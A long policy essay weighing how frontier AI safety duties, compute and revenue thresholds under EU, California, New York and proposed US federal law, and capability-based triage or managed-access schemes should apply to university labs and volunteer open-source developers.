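# Proportionate safety obligations for academic labs and individual open-source developers

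## What frontier safety frameworks require, and who counts as a small developer

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model crosses a set limit. Large companies wrote the existing frameworks for their own use. The biggest of them spend billions of dollars a year and employ full-time safety staff. Small developers are the university groups, small nonprofits and individual programmers who also train, modify and publish AI models and tools, mostly without any safety staff. The question is which of a large company's safety duties make sense for four doctoral students or one volunteer, and who should take on the rest.

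### What the frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that have done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve in September 2026.

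All twelve are companies, but many well-funded companies have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral should publish one. Small developers download and build on models from all four, so a student may be building on a model that no framework covers.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve documents into nine elements. The list below regroups them, with METR's counts, and adds incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes both additions as legal duties on frontier developers in California and the European Union, where the law now also makes frameworks binding on the largest companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that New York and Illinois have followed California's example.

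- Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nine of the twelve frameworks have thresholds.
- Capability testing measures how close a model comes to a threshold, usually before release and at intervals during training. Seven companies undertake to draw out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test would understate the danger.
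- Safeguards before deployment include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking who the users are. All twelve frameworks have some.
- Security of weights means protecting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from thieves and from the company's own insiders. Eleven companies promise it.
- Conditions for halting state when the company will hold back a release (nine frameworks) or stop developing a model (eight). According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.
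- Named internal responsibility gives a particular person or committee the job of running the tests and acting on the results. All twelve frameworks contain some form of accountability, a heading under which METR counts both internal and outside oversight.
- Outside assessment brings in people independent of the company to test its models or review its reasoning. Six companies pledged independent audits at the White House in September 2026, with no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's.
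- Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Whistleblower protection bars the company from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger. In California large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.
- Publication and revision keep the framework public and up to date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

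Small developers have no finished standard to copy. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the companies' documents and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score only 51%, though that is almost three times the median. The companies also set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category in February 2026, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept cyber thresholds of different types. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. Zhu tracked commitments across versions and classed 75% of the changes as weakening or removing a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the company's account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed. A language model did the first round of coding and no second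 person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

METR has also drafted a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models lag behind the best. The developer begins with inexpensive benchmark tests. The requirements stay light as long as the model scores below a set level in general ability, scores below further levels in tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer must test the model thoroughly, strengthen safeguards and, if those fall short, halt.

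This staged design looks well suited to small developers, but the rest of the template fits them badly. It has blanks for a chief executive, a reviewing committee and an outside auditor whom the developer consults every three to six months, and a volunteer has none of these. Its reference scores come from 2024 models, so anyone using it now would have to set new ones.

### Four kinds of small developer

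Small developers do quite different things, and which framework elements could even apply to them depends on what they do.

Some university groups train models from scratch, on a university cluster or donated cloud time. They choose the data and design and decide whether to publish the result, so no upstream developer shares the responsibility. They are usually limited by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Legislators also use training compute to determine when safety obligations apply, because they can set a threshold in advance and developers can estimate their own totals before training starts. According to Kodama and Chen, the European Union's safety requirements begin at 10^25 FLOP and California's at 10^26. University groups normally work far below both thresholds. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on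 biological sequences may deserve more attention than a much larger one trained on novels, which is why METR's template excludes specially trained biology models from the light regime regardless of their scores.

Other groups start from somebody else's open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or skills. For example, four doctoral students might fine-tune a general model on several thousand court judgments so that it drafts better legal summaries. The original developer has already paid for nearly all the compute, and the students get nearly all the capability from the original model. They may also lose some of its safeguards without noticing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened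 a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage.

Some open-source maintainers publish collections of modified models. A maintainer is the person or small team that looks after an open-source project, often unpaid. They may compress a model so that it runs on a laptop, merge two models into one, or strip out the training that makes a model refuse requests. The work on each model can take an afternoon. They modify models in order to publish them, and although they can later delete a file from the download page, they cannot recall the copies that other people have made.

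Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. They also reported that the code-sharing site GitHub had counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about double the year before. Neither figure separates volunteers from companies.

A fourth kind of small developer maintains an agent tool and publishes no model. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks of many steps, using tools, with relatively little human intervention. The maintainer writes the software that lets a model run commands, open web pages, edit files and try again after a failure. The user supplies the model, by downloading one or paying a company for access. The project has no weights to guard or training compute to count, so a rule written for models would not cover it. Yet the software affects what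 a model can do. Under METR's template, developers should test a model with several such programs, because a poor one would make the model look less capable than it is. The maintainer also sets the defaults, such as whether the agent must ask before it deletes a file.

One person can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, the students with the legal model become publishers of a modified model when they upload it.

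### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement over modified models turns on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Anterola and colleagues offer a way to write such a quantity down. For each route to harm, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate the harm due to AI by taking this product with the AI system available, subtracting the same product without it, and adding up the differences over all the routes. They then multiply the total by a factor for the form of release. Public access through a company's own interface counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more, because users can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. The factor's values are illustrative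 assumptions and are not yet based on measurements.

The result depends heavily on what "without it" means. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000, for a yearly total of $100,000. A company then publishes an open-weight model that raises the success rate to 3%, and the total rises to $300,000. Next, a volunteer uploads a compressed copy that runs on a cheap laptop. A few more criminals can now use the model, so attempts rise to 1,100 and the total to $330,000. That is $230,000 more harm than in a world without AI, but the volunteer's copy added only $30,000 to what the original model already allowed.

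Companies use the earlier kind of baseline in their own thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. This is reasonable for a company deciding about a model it trained itself, but applying it to the volunteer would make one unpaid person answer for the original developer's decision. With the later baseline, if each release need only be compared with the one before it, a long series of small steps can each pass without anyone having to account for their growing combined effect.

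### Proportionality

Proportionality here means matching a duty to the hazard of the work, the developer's control over how people use the result, and the developer's means (money, staff and expertise). Existing documents already apply parts of this. On hazard, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes strong protection of weights depend on how a model compares with those anyone can already download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than the free ones. On control and means, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, recommends dividing responsibilities according to each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond.

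The three measures often imply different obligations. Suppose the four doctoral students fine-tune an open-weight model on virology protocols to help a neighbouring laboratory plan its experiments, and want to publish it. Because the hazard could be serious, by that measure they should test the model as carefully as a company would, perhaps with a trial that compares how well novices do with and without it. But they lack the means, since they have no biosecurity specialist and no money for a trial. They have full control of the model until they upload it and almost none afterwards, so a duty to monitor users would achieve nothing, but a duty to stop and consult someone before publishing might achieve a good deal. The company that trained the original model has the specialists but does not know about the students.

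There are five main positions on what should happen in a case like this. The first would exempt small developers by size, because the heavy duties belong to companies that can afford them. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the California law for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". The second would tie duties to what a model can do, whoever trained it, so the virology model would attract scrutiny and the legal one would not. The third would send the students to a review committee at their university, much as researchers who experiment on people must go to one. The fourth would rely on professional norms: conference rules, model cards (short documents that state a model's uses, training, test results and limits) and release checklists (questions a developer answers before publishing). The fifth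 would place the main duties on better-equipped parties: the sites that host models, the funders who pay for the work, and the companies whose models small developers modify.

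## The case for exempting small developers by size

Legislators in the US and Europe have mostly dealt with small developers by setting thresholds. The heaviest duties do not apply if a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train or its developer earns less than a certain amount. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the main federal bill of July 2026, defended this approach by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". He wanted to target a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

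### Why a size limit appeals

The main advantage of a size limit is that developers know whether they are exempt before they start training a model. A duty that depends on what the model can do is much harder to plan for, because nobody knows whether it applies until the model has been trained and tested. A size limit also means less work for the regulator, which can watch a short list of companies instead of examining thousands of university projects, nearly all of them harmless.

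Safety duties also have large fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a framework, paying an outside auditor and keeping someone on call for incidents costs $2 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while a laboratory funded by a $400,000 grant would need five times its budget. The laboratory would stop publishing models, or stop training them, rather than become safer.

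If compliance costs drove out small developers, safety would suffer as well as science. University groups and volunteers do much of the independent work on how models fail, and they need models they can open up and alter. Duties that only rich companies can afford would also protect those companies from competitors.

The remaining argument is that a new dangerous ability should appear first in the models of the developers who use the most compute, since they have so far produced the most capable general models. By the time a university can reproduce the ability, the large companies will have tested for it and other people will probably have access to it. I find this the most important argument for an exemption, but it is also the one that depends most on the facts, since it works for general models and much less well for specialised ones.

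### How a 2024 veto shaped the limits

The first big fight over these limits was in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also models that could be expected to perform about as well. Small developers could not easily tell whether the second test applied to them. Legislators replaced it with a cost test, so that the bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train. They also added a separate limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million for people who modify a model.

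These changes did not satisfy many academics and open-source developers. They feared that companies would stop publishing weights if they could be liable for what others did with them, and university research depends on those weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties. It mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, and it has no shutdown requirement.

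### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework.

According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has some duties. Before or when it releases a model, it must publish a short transparency report, which can be a model card, giving a contact address, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents on the same timetable as a large company, and it may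 not punish staff who warn of a catastrophic danger. But Gluck says the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

The law requires nothing for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below this threshold, but a developer that has only such models can ignore the law entirely.

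New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same structure as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report regardless of revenue and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

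Unlike California's law, the New York law also exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaged in academic research. The exemption extends to Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for research institutions in the state. A nonprofit outside a university or a volunteer working at home would have to rely on the compute limit instead.

California's omission hardly matters at present, because universities work far below 10^26 FLOP. But a revenue test suits them poorly, because it counts the whole university's revenue when proportionality depends on the laboratory's own resources. A big research university can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If one of its laboratories ever crossed the compute threshold, SB 53 would seem to put the university in the same class as the largest AI companies, even if the laboratory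 had six people and no sales.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. A federal bill's sponsors group it with the other two as closely related statutes on frontier safety (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

### The European Union's compute marks

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller developers than the American laws do, but offsets this with exemptions. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and development before a model goes on the market. It is also limited to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, which probably excludes most hobbyists. However, a university that publishes a model for everyone to use can become a "provider" with duties under the Act.

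The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model normally has four duties:

- keep technical documentation for the regulator
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

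The first two do not apply if the provider publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Open-source providers must meet these duties too, and they lose their exemption from documenting the model for regulators and downstream developers.

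Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, the provider's duties cover only the modification. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, so a modifier who cannot find or estimate the original figure instead uses a threshold of one third of 10^23 FLOP, or one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model.

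The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and extends some concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The Commission's proposal did not change the 10^25 mark or the open-source exemption.

### Where real projects fall

Developers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

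compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Apertus shows what this means for a university. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, published it in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

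6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Apertus's training compute is 63 times the EU's lower threshold, so it counts as a general-purpose model, and 63% of the systemic-risk threshold. If the same model had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens, it would have crossed the higher threshold, and two universities would have taken on the safety duties of a frontier company.

Because the team released Apertus under a free licence, it needed only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. It published both, in the form of a document describing how the project follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a public summary for the EU. The team also left out data from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and it provided addresses for copyright and privacy complaints. A careful research group might do much of this anyway. But Apertus had a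 national supercomputer and a large staff, so it is weak evidence about what four doctoral students could manage.

The students who fine-tune a model on court judgments are in a different world. Say they have 5,000 judgments of 10,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, and they start from a model with 8 billion parameters:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

If the original developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, it used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the one-third limit is 2.4 × 10^23. The students used 100,000 times less than that. Because both runs have the same number of parameters, the rule depends only on how many tokens each run used. The students would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to become providers, and hardly anyone outside a large company fine-tunes on that scale.

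| Project or legal mark | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| EU mark for general-purpose models | 10^23 |
| EU one-third mark for modifying that 8-billion-parameter model | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| EU mark for systemic risk | 10^25 |
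| California and New York frontier mark | 10^26 |

A 70-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 240 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many as Apertus was, before an American law applied to it. None of these thresholds cover agent tools, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for some such software.

### The federal position in the United States

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In August 2026 the White House issued a framework for testing advanced models that exempts American open models. Unlike the exemptions above, this one depends on how a developer releases a model and where the developer is based, so it seems to cover a rich American company that publishes its weights as fully as it covers a student.

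The bills in Congress rely on size, but they have not settled on how to measure it. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, used California's revenue line of $500 million a year, according to ArcaMax. By July the same lead sponsors had changed the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begins at 10^26 FLOP, as the state laws do, and then sorts frontier developers by both revenue and spending over the previous three years:

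- A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical incidents.
- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

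The revenue threshold for the middle group is $50 million over three years, down from $500 million in one year in the June draft. The spending test is the main protection for small developers. It would also protect rich universities with small AI laboratories, since few if any universities spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The definitions contain no exemption for universities or open weights, and the bill lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

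The federal bill counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's compute, so students who fine-tune an open model that took more than 10^26 FLOP could worry that they have made a frontier model. They probably would not be frontier developers, because the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a model "using" that much compute, and the students used a tiny fraction of it. California's definition is clearer because it counts the compute that the developer itself uses or intends to use. Similar wording would remove the doubt in the federal bill.

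The bill's effect on the states was a bigger concern for anyone worried about the risks from small developers. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Combined with a high federal threshold, this could have left small developers free of such duties under federal law and states unable to impose them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) made a similar but broader complaint about the June draft. He called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its override of state law made it harmful on balance.

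Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat on the July bill, has since dropped that approach. She issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried her statement that the full text would follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets a minimum that states may exceed. The July bill has not advanced beyond committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

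Two rival bills have appeared since November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. It also reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer of advanced models to get approval before each release. That is the right time to intervene for open weights, since nobody can recall the copies later, but the requirement would be a heavy burden for any university within its scope.

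The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes duties for "frontier labs" but gives no compute or revenue figure. For small developers, the important detail in such a liability rule is who counts as the developer of a modified model. If it were whoever changed the model last, volunteers would carry a risk they could not insure against.

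Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He focuses on the government's power to restrain companies like Anthropic and says little about how the draft treats small developers.

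### Do compute and revenue track danger?

The main objection to size limits is that neither compute nor revenue measures what the laws are meant to prevent. The four students could fine-tune their model on virology protocols instead of court judgments, using the same 50 million tokens and 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so any compute limit would apply equally to both models. A volunteer who strips out a model's training to refuse dangerous requests may need even less compute, and the change would count as a trivial modification under the EU's one-third rule.

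Supporters of size limits can fairly answer part of this objection. They need compute only to pick out models that deserve an expensive examination, not to measure danger precisely, and for general models it does this reasonably well. If the limit catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests. The dangerous models it misses are a more serious problem, and supporters have to argue that such models are rare or add little to what people can already do.

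Revenue is a weaker proxy than compute. It is a reasonable test to consider because it indicates whether a developer can afford a duty, but it can be badly misleading even about that. A new company might raise $5 billion from investors, spend it all on training and have nothing to sell yet. Under SB 53 that company is not a large frontier developer. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's middle group, because the July text requires a developer to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. Requiring only one of the two would cover the new company, but it would also cover every frontier developer with revenue above $50 million, however little it had spent, including a university that crossed the compute line. Keeping only the spending test would work better.

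A fixed compute limit also becomes outdated as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about what Apertus took. A limit that now separates the largest companies from everyone else would then exempt a university model with the same abilities. By that time, the abilities might no longer be new and society might have adapted to them, but a model that can help someone make a weapon today can still do so in four years.

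The usual reply is that legislators can revise the thresholds. How good this reply is depends on the law.

The EU has a fairly good way to correct its training compute threshold. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations without a new act of parliament. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria.

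California's process is slower. Gluck notes that the state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions before January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Still, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators from January on tougher AI proposals, including emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that improves itself. These measures are aimed at the very top of the range.

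The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow its thresholds to be raised but not lowered. A new official in the Commerce Department would review them at least every two years, taking account of advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. The ban on lowering them is hard to justify. Raising a compute threshold makes sense if models that were once at the frontier have become harmless, but better algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower it. A sensible rule would allow both. The bill also tells the official to set the thresholds so that they cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk, and an official who can only raise them could not always do that.

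Raising or lowering a compute limit can keep it near the frontier as the frontier moves, but compute still won't distinguish a dangerous small model from a harmless one. A separate limit for a hazardous field does somewhat better. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold is about 40,000 times the compute the students would need to fine-tune a model on virology protocols. To cover them, California would have to lower its general threshold by a factor of about 40 million, which would also cover the students with the court judgments and a large share of everyone else who fine-tunes a model.

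## The case for duties that follow a model's capabilities

A rule based on capabilities would treat the four students' legal and virology models differently, although both took the same amount of compute. People who favour this approach argue that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether it comes from students or a company. They would impose duties when a model is hazardous and consider the developer's size only when deciding how much help to offer.

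Biology is the usual example. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues write in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation increasingly allow new actors to obtain capabilities that only state programmes used to have. How much small AI developers have contributed is a separate factual question.

A capability-based duty would also apply just before publication, when a small developer has its one good opportunity to prevent harm. Özcan and colleagues write that published weights have "no undo button". They also doubt that licence terms offer much protection, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to military use despite an explicit ban.

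### How such a duty would work

The proposals differ in their details, but most would fit a procedure with three steps:

1. Triage: the developer answers a few quick questions. Does the model have special training in a hazardous field, such as virology or cyberattack? Does the change remove safeguards? Can the model do anything dangerous that existing downloads can't? If every answer is no, the developer publishes as usual.
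2. Testing: if any answer is yes, someone tests the model for the ability that caused the concern.
3. Decision: if the test finds a serious hazard, the developer adds safeguards, limits access to vetted users or does not publish.

Triage is meant to save effort. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most severe risks. Suppose small developers publish 1,000 models in a month, and half an hour of triage on each one flags 30 of them. The triage would take about 60 working days, and testing the 30 flagged models for 20 days each would take another 600, compared with 20,000 to test all 1,000. But if five of the models are dangerous and triage misses one of them, nobody will test it.

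The legal model would pass triage in minutes. A volunteer who strips out a model's refusals would have to do more than triage, though a brief test should be enough for a weak model. Triage for agent tools would need different questions, because the danger comes from combining the software with somebody else's model. The EU chapter covers only models, although it expects developers to consider the software that others may build around them.

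### Tiered release of open weights

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportionate to demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set the risk thresholds and publish the test methods. The developer would then test its model against specific threats and choose a form of release:

- Most models could remain open to everyone.
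- If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already work in a similar way.
- Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them run experiments without obtaining the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

For most small teams, this would require little beyond triage. A team with a hazardous model would have to check applicants' credentials and maintain a secure system for years, which four students could not do. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the cost and say that developers committed to openness should be ready to invest in such systems. That is reasonable to ask of Meta but not of a volunteer. Özcan and colleagues also note that community projects such as those of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research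 group, typically have no formal process for deciding on a release.

Verified downloads still put the weights on other people's computers, and one careless recipient can leak them. A team that is seriously worried should prefer the sandbox if somebody else will run it.

### The EU's "similarly safe" route

The EU chapter gives a detailed example of how one developer could rely on the safety assessment of another developer's model instead of repeating the work. Few small developers will ever use it, since the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

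The developer begins with a safe reference model. This must either have completed a full risk assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

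- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this judgement itself, with a margin for uncertainty, and answers to the AI Office. If the model qualifies, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. In METR's example framework, which draws on the code, the developer also does not have to repeat the full assessment every six months.

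The students' legal model would probably meet all three conditions, provided they checked whether fine-tuning had weakened its safeguards. They might still struggle to show that they knew enough about the original model. Under the code, developers automatically count as knowing enough only if they have all the information needed for a full assessment, and a company that publishes weights may keep its training data and internal test results private. The virology model would fail the first condition, because its new training creates a new route to harm.

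If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped. By then the students may have graduated, and even if they haven't, they could not recall the weights.

Smaller companies get some relief elsewhere in the chapter. They may report in less detail, and they can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release, but they must still hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable. This division seems right because it reduces paperwork and keeps the central safety duty intact. However, the clauses refer to small and medium-sized enterprises, and a six-person laboratory inside a large university may not count as one.

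The drafters themselves doubt that compute will remain a good trigger. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and asked the Commission to explore thresholds that account for capabilities.

### Restricting hazardous biological data

Another option is to control the data that a dangerous model would need. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data:

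| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species or avoid detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Transmissibility, severity and resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
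| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural forms, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment |

The evidence for this approach comes from two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left some viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses, though fine-tuning Evo 2 on such data restored some of the ability. This fine-tuning requires the data, so restricting the most hazardous datasets could make it safer to publish models openly. It would also put most of the work on the few laboratories that produce such data rather than on the many people who train models.

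Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. The lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies and researchers without government grants.

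A small team working with data at the upper levels would send its code to the secure environment and receive only checked results. If it trained a model there on highly hazardous data, it could not take the weights out, and so could not publish them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees to help cover running costs, because small laboratories could not build their own.

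The proposal would not restrict existing data. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif explains that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health research. Most of the data for future biological models does not exist yet, so there is still time to control it. But it is unclear how broad the controls would have to be, and Yassif asks whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough.

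Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question, but they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If this works widely, the levels will need revision. The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet their definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. A small laboratory would need those details before it could classify anything with confidence.

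### Managed access to biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk for models. Access depends on a model's level and on whether users receive the whole model or only an API, which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's server.

| Level, with an example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
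|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: a general model of protein or genetic sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
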